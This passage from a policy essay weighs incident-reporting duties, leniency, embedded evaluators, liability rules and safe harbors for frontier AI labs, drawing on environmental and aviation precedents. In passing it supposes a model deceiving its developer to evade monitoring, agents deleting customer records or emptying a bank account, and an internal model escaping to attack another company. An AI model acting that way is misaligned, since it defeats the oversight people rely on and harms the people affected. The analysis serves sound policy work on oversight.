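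| Public access | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
| Published summary | Yearly and anonymized, from 2027 | Yearly and anonymized, from 2028 |

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the RAISE Act's marked departures from California's law. A lab may not understand what happened after three days, so its first report could contain mistakes, but both states let developers correct a report later. New York's wording makes it harder for a lab to postpone the deadline by never formally concluding that an incident occurred.

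Few events qualify as a "critical safety incident". Both laws cover harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as model theft or loss of control that causes death or injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the developer does not have to report deception that occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

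That exception is good for testing, since a lab can try to make its model misbehave without having to report the misbehavior. But the laws still favor a lab that monitors its models less in everyday use. If Lab R reads its models' activity logs and catches one hiding its actions, it has 15 days to tell California, while Lab N has nothing to report if it doesn't read its logs, because it hasn't discovered anything.

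Neither state's reporting rules prevent officials from using a report against the company that filed it. Suppose Lab R's report shows that the deception went unnoticed for a month because the lab had skipped a weekly check it promised in its safety framework. California's attorney general could learn of the broken promise from the report and seek a penalty. New York goes further by telling the office that receives reports to consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. NASA's program, by contrast, exists to keep pilots' reports away from people who could punish the pilots. The exemption from public records requests keeps journalists and competitors from getting a report that way, but it does not clearly stop a court from ordering a lab to produce its own copy.

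LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of incident reports are unclear. That uncertainty alone may discourage candor, as the Justice Department's experience before 1993 suggests.

Labs do have to report, so silence carries its own penalty, up to $1 million for a large developer in California. Suppose a report would cost a lab *K* in investigations, lawsuits and lost business, and a lab that hides an incident and gets caught pays both *K* and the penalty. Reporting is then the cheaper choice only if

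*K ≤ p(K + $1 million).*

At a 20% chance of detection, *K* can be no more than $250,000. A serious incident could easily cost a frontier lab far more than that. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack less than four months after OpenAI disclosed it. The suit may be justified, but a lab that discovers an attack nobody else has noticed will probably consider that suit when deciding whether to disclose the attack.

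Both states could lower *K* by barring their attorneys general from using a timely report as evidence that its author broke the law, while leaving them free to use evidence they obtain independently. This would lead to disputes about which evidence was independent. The restriction also would not bind federal agencies or other states, so a single federal rule would protect reporters better.

### Evaluators inside the lab

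Oversight can also depend less on a lab's willingness to report its own problems. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

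The theory of self-reporting helps explain why evaluators could matter. If a violation carries a $1 million fine and evaluators raise the chance of its discovery from 20% to 80%, the most a lab will pay to report it first rises from $200,000 to $800,000. The regulator can then offer a smaller discount on the fine.

Evaluators could also reduce the penalty on testing by running their own tests. In the example with the $1 million flaw, the lab avoided testing because it was half as likely to get caught if it never looked. If evaluators had a 60% chance of finding the flaw whether or not the lab tested, a fine of about $1.7 million would make the lab expect to pay $1 million for leaving the flaw unfixed. Testing and fixing it for $600,000 would then be cheaper.

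This works only if the evaluators are at Lab N too. If only Lab R admits them, outsiders will find more of Lab R's problems while Lab N's stay hidden, and officials who act on what they know will act against Lab R. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily, as Anthropic did, therefore takes on a burden that its rivals avoid until the law requires them to do the same.

Evaluators also depend on the lab in other ways. A lab that chooses and pays its evaluators can replace them, and its staff can discuss problems in meetings they do not attend. A law could reduce these risks by having the regulator approve each evaluation team, giving the team the right to contact the regulator without the lab's permission, and requiring the lab to explain any dismissal.

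Lawmakers would also have to decide who gets credit for a discovery. Under a rule like the EPA's, a lab might lose its discount if evaluators found the problem first, so its staff would have a reason not to tell evaluators about potential problems. Giving the lab full credit for anything it reports within, say, seven days of an evaluator's discovery would mostly remove that reason.

### Whether leniency protects serious wrongdoing

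The main objection to leniency is that a company could break the rules on purpose, report itself and avoid punishment. Theory supports this worry when leniency is too generous. If a company that reports itself pays nothing, a violation that used to cost it an expected $200,000 becomes free, and it has less reason to prevent the violation.

US states varied in how lenient they were toward companies that audited themselves. Some granted a privilege that kept audit documents out of court, others granted immunity from penalties, and many did both. Guerrero and Innes followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that the privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it. States that chose sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

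Most leniency programs try to prevent abuse by excluding the worst cases:

| Program | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Repeated violations, and those that caused or may cause serious harm |
| Aviation reporting | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, and pilots with another violation in the past five years |
| Cartel leniency | Every company after the first, and any that led the cartel or coerced others to join |
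| Forecast safe harbor | Forecasts the company knew were false (at least if it gave no adequate warning), initial public offerings, and companies with certain recent securities offenses |

Similar exclusions would make sense for AI. A lab should not get leniency if it switched off its monitoring to meet a launch date, or if it reports the same failure for the third time without having fixed the cause. Excluding harmful violations is more difficult, because a lab that expects no leniency for a serious incident has less reason to report one. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA from 1995 to 2020, and the agency refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Serious violations may have been rare, or companies may not have reported them.

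Cartel leniency programs take the opposite approach and forgive a serious, deliberate crime, because cartels are secret and prosecutors would otherwise miss many of them. By the same reasoning, leniency for AI incidents should depend partly on how likely outsiders are to find out. If a lab's agents shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital already knows, and the public gains little by forgiving the lab in exchange for a confession. If a lab discovers that its model has been evading its monitoring for months, perhaps nobody else knows. With a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the lab's expected fine for staying silent is $50,000, so it has a financial reason to report only if reporting would cost less than that.

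## Liability and safe harbors

A frontier lab has more to lose from the lawsuits that could follow an accident than from a $1 million fine. People injured by an AI system can sue its developer, but they usually have to prove negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. In the economist's version of this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. A $10 million filter that lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1% prevents an average of $20 million in harm, so leaving it out would be negligent.

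Plaintiffs have to show what the company could have foreseen and done, and the company's own documents are often the best evidence. If Lab R studied the filter, wrote down these figures and then postponed the work, plaintiffs can use its memo to show both. A court can also find Lab N negligent for never studying the filter, but the plaintiffs will need experts to work out what Lab R's memo contains on one page.

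In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan argues that this is especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

### Safety rules and promises as evidence

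Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal safety rules against it. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Her lawyers showed the jury the store's manual, which required employees to clean up spills immediately and never leave one unattended. The trial judge told jurors that breaking these rules tended to show what Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000, to be reduced by 30% for her share of the fault.

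In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because jurors must apply an objective standard of care instead of the company's own. A company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires, perhaps only to keep a store looking neat. The court favored this principle because it lets companies adopt the best precautions without making them legal requirements. New York's courts have taken a similar approach. In *Danbois v. New York*, which concerned a railroad crossing that no crew member had protected, the court approved an instruction that a company rule would not help the plaintiff if it required more than reasonable care.

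These decisions protect a careful company only partly, because the jury still learns that the company broke its own rule. Suppose Lab R requires two engineers to review every overnight job its agents run, while a reasonable developer would use one. One night the second engineer skips the review, and an agent deletes a customer's records. Under Indiana's approach, Lab R should win because one engineer's review met the standard, while Lab N, which reviews nothing, should lose a similar case. But only Lab R's jury will hear an employee admit to breaking a safety rule.

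A promise of protection can create a new legal duty. Under Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, anyone who undertakes a service that another person needs for safety must use reasonable care. The provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger or if the victim relied on the service. Suppose Lab R offers to warn a hospital about attacks that use its model, so the hospital cancels its own monitoring. If the lab then carelessly misses an attack, it may have to pay for injuries to patients. Lab N has no such duty because it never offered warnings.

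The doctrine is reasonable here because the hospital would have been safer if Lab R had offered nothing. Lab R can also limit its exposure by stating clearly what its monitoring doesn't cover. The doctrine would be harder to defend if courts applied it to precautions that nobody relied on and that made nobody less safe.

*Defensive AI* argues that liability could apply to safety training. If a developer trains a chatbot to withhold medical information to avoid lawsuits and a patient is harmed as a result, the developer may be liable for the omission. The paper notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in 2025. That decision is far from a ruling that withholding medical advice is negligent.

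### Viscusi's mock jurors

The best evidence that jurors punish companies for studying risks is an experiment in *Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), which presented a car-safety case to 489 people eligible for jury service. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the car's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. It kept the old design, and courts had awarded $800,000 in compensation. Respondents decided whether to add punitive damages and how much to award.

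Each person read only one version of the case. In some versions, the company had compared costs and benefits before making its decision. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarizes the results, along with those of a sequel with 206 people:

| What the company did before keeping the design | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
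| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, as the courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the government did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: analysis, plus an account of how similar studies had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors punished the company more when it valued lives more highly. Viscusi suggests that the company's figure of $3 million per life worked as an anchor, because jurors wanted the penalty to exceed it. Explaining to jurors why such studies are useful lowered the median award, but only to the amount awarded against a company that had done no study.

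The company kept the dangerous design in every version, so the first three rows isolate the effect of the analysis fairly well. But they do not show jurors punishing a correct decision. At $3 million per life, the change would have cost $40 million and brought $30 million in benefits. Viscusi's 2015 article, however, puts the value of a life in the economic research of that period at about $7 million, which raises the benefits to $70 million and means the company should have made the change. Respondents who thought $3 million was too low therefore had good reason to think so. They were still inconsistent, since a company that made the same mistake without calculating anything paid a tenth as much.

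MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts Viscusi's findings but questions the explanation. Viscusi had partly blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate afterwards how predictable an accident was. But every respondent knew about the accident, so the experiment could not test whether that knowledge changed their judgment. Jurors may object to trading lives for money, in which case better arithmetic would not persuade them. MacCoun also warns that simulations can show that a bias exists but cannot measure its size in real trials, where jurors deliberate rather than decide alone as Viscusi's respondents did.

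Some real verdicts fit the experiment. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a Chevrolet Malibu caught fire in a crash and burned six people. An internal memo had valued preventing such fires at about $2.40 per vehicle, and the plaintiffs said a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that the company should have valued the benefit at $77, so the analysis that hurt it in court was also badly wrong. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch after hearing that a better part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle.

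Courts often reduce or overturn the largest awards. In the Ford Pinto case, the trial judge cut a $125 million punitive award to $3.5 million, according to Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*. An appeals court threw out the punitive award against Chrysler. Even so, a company deciding whether to commission a risk study will remember the headlines about the original awards.

Viscusi believes that carmakers stopped studying risks because juries had punished companies for doing so. In 2014, General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. The company's 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety study of the switch, and employees had been told to avoid words such as "defect". This evidence is circumstantial, because a company might hide a deadly fault even if juries had never punished anyone for studying risks.

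Large AI developers cannot stop assessing risks altogether, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their assessments, but they can leave out the numbers. "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" is safer to show a jury than "we estimate a 2% chance of a serious attack", but it is much less useful to anyone trying to prevent an attack.

### The rule on later repairs

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem involving repairs. If a new handrail could be used in court as proof that the old staircase was dangerous, the owner might wait until after the trial to install it. *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. According to the official notes, a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, since people also make repairs after blameless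 accidents. The more important reason in the notes is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

The rule against using later repairs to prove fault has limits. If a defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible, plaintiffs may use a repair to show that it was, and a court admitted a later design change by Boeing on this ground. The rule also generally does not cover reviews and studies of an accident, according to the legal treatise *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. A lab that writes a frank account of what went wrong may therefore create evidence for plaintiffs that it would avoid by quietly fixing its model. Massachusetts has extended the rule's protection to the results of a defendant's own investigation, according to the state's guidance.

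Timing can also favor the slower lab, because Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose both labs sell models that attackers can trick into erasing files. Lab R finds the flaw in March and adds a safeguard to its newest version in April. In May, a customer still using the old version loses data and sues. Rule 407 does not stop that customer from telling the jury about the April safeguard. Lab N adds the same safeguard in June, after one of its customers suffers a similar loss, and the rule bars that customer from using the safeguard to prove fault.

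A complete ban on evidence of earlier precautions would go too far. Lab R knew about the flaw in March, and its customer may fairly ask why nobody sent a warning. A narrower rule would let plaintiffs prove what the lab knew and whom it warned, but would bar them from arguing that the old version was defective merely because the new one is safer.

### How a safe harbor works

Evidence rules change what a jury sees, whereas a safe harbor, like the one for company forecasts, limits liability itself for companies that meet its conditions. The strength of that protection depends mostly on who has to prove what:

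| Form | What the developer must prove | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | That it qualifies, usually early in the case | That an exception applies, such as recklessness |
| Affirmative defense | That it met every condition | The ordinary case, including carelessness |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | That it met the conditions for the presumption | That it was careless anyway |

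A presumption of reasonable care may add little, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters more if the law requires especially strong evidence to overcome it.

Suppose a lab expects its models to cause $100 million in harm each year, and victims have a 40% chance of proving negligence. Ignoring legal fees, the lab expects to pay $40 million. With immunity, it would pay nothing. With an affirmative defense that it has an 80% chance of proving, it would expect to pay $8 million. With a presumption that lowers the victims' chances to 30%, it would expect to pay $30 million. If meeting the conditions costs $15 million a year, the lab will meet them in exchange for immunity or an affirmative defense, but not for the presumption.

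The lab's savings come at the victims' expense unless the safe harbor's conditions prevent enough accidents. Without a safe harbor, victims in this example bear $60 million of their own losses. Under immunity they bear all their losses, so the conditions would have to prevent 40% of the harm to leave victims as a group no worse off.

### Existing laws and proposals

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defense when people sue them over a data breach. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The requirements depend on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. The law expressly does not create a minimum standard, so a business without such a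 program should be no worse off in court than before.

As in SB 53, the words "comply with" can penalize a company for setting itself a stricter standard than it has to. Suppose a framework would accept installing an urgent update within 30 days. A company whose own program allows only 7 days could lose its defense if it takes 12, while a company whose program allows 30 would keep it. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the defense depend only on whether the company met the framework.

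There is little evidence that the Ohio law prevents breaches. Most data breach suits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts have had few chances to decide what counts as reasonable conformity. Companies also had commercial reasons to adopt these frameworks. Several states have passed similar laws, but the idea's popularity with legislators isn't evidence that it works. A comparison of breaches at similar companies in Ohio and its neighbors, before and after 2018, would be more informative. Connecticut's 2021 version protects companies only from punitive damages, which fits Viscusi's findings well because victims can still recover their losses.

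Texas's AI act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The defense also covers violations discovered through feedback from others, or through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Lab R can use the testing defense if its testers find a violation, but Lab N cannot if it never tested.

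The Texas defense covers few of the legal risks a frontier lab faces. The act mostly prohibits building or using AI with the intent to do specific wrongs, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, so an ordinary accident would not violate it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and its defenses do not apply when victims sue under ordinary injury law, where the victims could still show a jury the same test results. The defense also does not clearly require the company to fix what it found, although another provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the state notifies them.

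California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. An early version offered developers of certified models an affirmative defense in suits over personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered developers immunity in a narrower set of cases, in which doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's design specification and a description of its tests and limitations. Neither bill became law in 2025.

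Like the incident-reporting laws, the RISE Act's disclosure condition would have favored developers that knew less about their systems' failures. Only a developer that discovered an important new type of failure would have had to update its documentation within 30 days or risk losing immunity.

Dean Ball proposes a broader safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to take part would be immune from injury suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for their own use of AI, including if an internal model escaped and attacked another company.

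The commission could revoke a certifier's license, which would end protection for every lab the certifier had approved. This would give labs a reason to avoid lenient certifiers, but a careful lab could also lose its protection because of another lab's accident. The commission could reduce that risk by giving blameless labs six months to find a new certifier.

Ball also considers weaker versions. Full protection could end at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, above which a lab would get only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would preserve liability for the worst accidents, where a mistake in the certifier's standards would harm the public most. Labs could instead get only the presumption for all claims, though Ball acknowledges that some companies might then decline to join.

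### Whether certainty rewards care

Supporters of safe harbors argue that a company will invest more in safety if it knows what the investment will bring. Ball expects that without a safe harbor, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first important AI standards, based on whichever accidents reach court first. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. By the estimates Ball cites, about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

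Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which are not liable when a customer uses their service to commit a crime. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI developers that keep control of their models can watch for illicit requests and make safeguards harder to defeat. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. The comparison is more persuasive for a developer that has published a model's weights and can no longer supervise its use, although that developer chose to give up control.

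The Institute for Law & AI considers it risky to limit liability while the harms from AI and the remedies for them remain so uncertain. A safe harbor rewards companies for meeting a particular standard, but nobody may yet know which standard is adequate for a new kind of model. Uncertainty about liability can also make companies safer, because a company that does not know exactly what a court will require has a reason to take extra precautions.

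In the November 2026 essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants regulation in addition to existing liability, with responsibility divided according to fault. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough. A compliance defense would presumably help Anthropic, so self-interest explains Amodei's opposition to it less easily than his support for rules his company already follows. However, Anthropic may expect to do better in court than less careful competitors.

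A month and a half earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft offered no general safe harbor from injury suits. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it preserved state common law on liability and that its high threshold for blocking a model would not absolve companies of liability for lesser harms. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his statement and criticizes the bill mainly for overriding state laws and making dangerous models too hard to block.

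Other critics focused on the evaluators who would check the labs' models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

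Leaving liability law unchanged would add to this problem. A lab that hired a demanding evaluator would pay more for its checks and could also give plaintiffs a longer list of known flaws to use. The draft would therefore have avoided shielding careless labs but kept the existing penalty for looking closely. The same is true of Amodei's November position unless lawmakers change the rules of evidence.

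The Lawfare article gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and would probably favor regulation if only one of the two were available. On that view, a legislature should not offer labs broad immunity in exchange for accepting rules it could simply impose. It could still offer narrower protection for precautions that go beyond those rules.

### Bunching at the standard

A safe harbor with a single fixed standard draws companies toward that standard, an effect economists call bunching. Careless companies improve to qualify, while companies that already exceeded the standard lose part of their reason to do so.

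Let *x* measure how careful a lab is. A lab's models cause expected harm of 100 − 10*x* each year. Care costs Lab N 1.25*x*² and Lab R 0.625*x*², perhaps because Lab R has better safety researchers. If both labs had to pay for all the harm they caused, Lab N would choose *x* = 4 and Lab R would choose *x* = 8, because at those levels a small increase in care would cost as much as it saved in damages.

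Now suppose a lab gets complete immunity at *x* = 6. Lab N raises its care from 4 to 6, because its total cost falls from 80 to 45. Lab R would pay 40 for care if it stayed at 8, but only 22.5 at 6, so it drops to 6. The table compares this with some other rules:

| Rule | Lab N's care | Lab R's care | Total expected harm | Harm victims pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs pay for all harm | 4 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
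| Full immunity at 6 | 6 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| Half protection at 6 | 6 | 6 | 80 | 40 |
| Half protection at 6, full immunity at 8 | 6 | 8 | 60 | 40 |

Full immunity at 6 leaves total harm unchanged, because Lab R's decline cancels Lab N's improvement, but victims now bear all of that harm. With other numbers, Lab N's improvement could easily outweigh Lab R's decline, particularly if most labs start below the standard. The first row is idealized, since real victims often fail to prove their cases.

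Bunching would be weaker if Lab R had other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation or its founders' convictions. It would do more damage if Lab R had the most capable model, because the same loss of care could cause much greater harm. A regulator could set the standard at 8, but Lab N would gain nothing by meeting it, because reaching 8 would cost it 80, the same as its total cost at 4.

### Protecting a lab that exceeds the standard

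Under graded protection, the last row of the table, the labs no longer both settle at the lower standard. Full immunity is too expensive for Lab N, so it stops at 6. Lab R stays at 8 because it pays 40 there, compared with 42.5 at 6. Total harm falls from 80 to 60.

The weakness of this design is that it gives nothing to people whom Lab R injures. A fund to which all developers contribute could pay them instead. Haykel (2025), in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, compares ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for audits and transparency, and "no-fault" schemes that compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Haykel suggests investigating combinations of the three. If each developer's contributions rose with the harm its models caused, the fund could also preserve some incentive to prevent accidents.

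Lab R gains only 2.5 by choosing the higher level in this example, so even a small legal penalty for ambitious rules could reverse its decision. If breaking its own stricter rules added 5 to its expected legal costs, it would return to 6. A statute could prevent this by adopting and strengthening the Indiana court's principle. Jurors would judge Lab R by the general standard of care, and its lawyers could keep a stricter internal rule out of the trial unless the lab had promised someone it would follow that rule.

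That protection should cover only the lab that took the extra precaution. If Lab R shows that reading agents' activity logs is cheap and effective, Lab N's victims should be able to argue to a jury that Lab N could have done the same. Otherwise the law would shield the careless lab and remove one of Lab R's commercial incentives to develop better safeguards, the possibility that its rivals will have to adopt them.

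Risk studies need a different rule because they reveal what a company knew. Viscusi would protect an analysis that uses the government's methods and its dollar value for a life. If the analysis found that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could present it in its defense, but plaintiffs could not introduce it separately. If the analysis favored the feature and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would get no protection. Under this rule, if a lab calculated that a $10 million filter would prevent $20 million in harm and then skipped the filter, it could not hide the calculation.

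The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to cars. Carmakers have decades of crash data, while a lab's estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may be little more than an informed guess. A lab that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could report 0.1% instead. Lawmakers could require labs to file their estimates with a regulator before release and have an independent evaluator check the reasoning. They could also limit the protection to punitive damages, so that victims could still be compensated if an estimate was wrong.

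Courts could also make it easier to sue a lab that has kept no records. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for AI models that behave in a way closely resembling a serious crime or that clearly violate legitimate expectations of safety. Victims could then take their case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. If Lab N's agent broke into a bank and emptied a customer's account, the customer could get a trial without an internal memo showing carelessness, so Lab N would gain less from not keeping records.

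## Voluntary programs that reward good performers

A voluntary program can benefit a careful lab every year, whereas a safe harbor helps only if someone sues the lab. A company agrees to do more than the law requires, and in return it gets public recognition, fewer inspections, more flexible rules or better access to government contracts. Delmas and Terlaak explain in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* that companies can reduce their regulatory burden, develop new skills before their competitors and show customers that they behave responsibly. Regulators, they add, can protect the environment with less conflict and expense than by issuing orders.

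Such a program could help Lab R by lowering *B_R* or raising *b*, but only if it can tell Lab R from a lab that merely signs up. More than 200 environmental programs of this kind existed in the United States by 2008, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), which reports an analysis of nine earlier studies with disappointing results. Darnall, one of the researchers, said that some companies received credit for joining without really adhering to the goals. The US programs below asked for very different things:

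| Program | Run by | What members had to do | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991–1995) | EPA | Promise to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals | Publicity and technical advice |
| Responsible Care (since the late 1980s) | Chemical industry association | Follow codes of conduct | A better reputation |
| Performance Track (2000–2009) | EPA | Have a good compliance record and set goals beyond the law | Fewer routine inspections, lighter reporting, flexible permits |
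| Voluntary Protection Programs (since 1982) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Run a thorough safety program and have few injuries | No routine inspections, a flag for the worksite |

### The threat behind a voluntary deal

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a company that agrees to cut pollution because the legislature might otherwise force it to. The company compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

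For example, let a law require 10 units of care, and let *x* units cost a company *x*² under the law but only 0.64*x*² under a deal that lets it choose its own methods. If the law has a probability *p* of passing, the company accepts any deal for which

*0.64x² ≤ 100p.*

| Chance of a law | Average care if the regulator waits for the law | Most care the company will agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
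| 16% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 36% | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 64% | 6.4 | 10 |

If the regulator wants as much care as possible, then at 36% both sides prefer any deal between 3.6 and 7.5 units to waiting. Where they settle depends on who bargains better. Segerson and Miceli find that some agreement is always possible, but the amount of care depends on how likely legislation is. A government that rules out AI legislation should therefore expect very little from a voluntary program. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to such programs because political opposition has blocked stronger tools.

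Companies can also act before anyone offers them a deal. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a strict law is expensive, companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily providing some of the law's benefits. If the law would bring the public benefits worth 50 and a campaign would cost 20, companies need to provide only slightly more than 30. The law would then add less than 20, so the campaign would not be worthwhile. The public does about as well as it would have after paying for the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. Consistent with this, Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic releases fell more where membership in conservation groups rose.

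A threat to regulate a whole industry lets some companies free-ride on the precautions of careful ones. For example, five labs might each face a rule costing 30 unless the industry as a whole takes precautions costing 75. If three labs split that cost, they pay 25 each and the other two pay nothing. None of the three will leave, because the two left in the deal would then have to pay 37.5 each, more than the rule would cost them, so they would give up and the rule would follow. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) analyzes this problem and finds that part of an industry may still have reason to join. The deal can therefore succeed while costing each careful lab 25 more than its rivals. A threat to regulate only the labs that stay out would correct this.

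### What the 33/50 program achieved

EPA launched the 33/50 program in February 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined. Members produced about 59% of the targeted releases in 1990. They could choose their own goals, and EPA did not penalize those that dropped out.

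The country reached the 50% goal a year early, but it is hard to tell how much the program contributed. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that releases fell by 596 million pounds from 1988 to 1992, with about 40% of the drop coming before the program started. In the two years after the launch, members cut their releases by 246 million pounds, or 41% of the total drop. That was a 34% reduction for members, compared with 22% for other companies. If members would otherwise have cut at the same rate as the others, joining accounted for about 87 million pounds, or 15% of the total drop.

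The 1988 base year explains much of the gap between the headline figure and this estimate. The National Academies point out that any cut a company made between 1988 and 1990 counted, whatever the reason. This made the base year poor for measuring the program's effect, but fair to companies that had acted early. Counting early cuts also did little harm to other companies, because recognizing one company's past cuts does not use up a fixed supply of allowances.

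Innes and Sam found little sign that companies joined mainly to get credit for old cuts. In their sample, companies that joined had reduced their releases by 18.5% before the program, compared with 35.5% for those that stayed out. So the companies that had cut proportionally more tended to miss the recognition, though they could have joined.

One valuable reward did depend on results, so companies could not get it just by joining 33/50. The Clean Air Act gave companies extra time to meet a new standard if they had greatly reduced their emissions before EPA proposed the standard. GAO reports that EPA picked the program's 17 chemicals partly so that cuts under 33/50 could qualify.

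Economists have disagreed about the program's effect ever since:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and concluded that joining reduced their releases from 1991 to 1993. Innes and Sam put that estimated reduction at less than 19%. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits.
- A 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that a treaty was already phasing out. It found reductions in some industries but not in others, as Bi and Khanna (2008) summarize it in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*.
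- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, covered 19 industry groups and attributed the decline from 1991 to 1995 to a trend unrelated to the program.
- Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers and estimated that joining cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level.

The last estimate is probably too high. Between 70% and 85% of the effect appeared in 1992, the first full year after most of these companies had joined. Few companies could redesign their factories that quickly, so some had probably planned the cuts before they joined. Innes and Sam corrected for this kind of self-selection, but such corrections depend on the statistical model.

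Later studies looked at individual factories. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared 2,034 factories owned by member companies and found that those that had made their own commitment to EPA did not reduce their releases more than those that had not. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster than nonparticipating ones. Both results could be right if the important differences were between companies rather than between factories of the same company. Member companies might have improved all their factories because of the program, or the program might have attracted companies that were improving anyway.

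### Whether members escaped inspections

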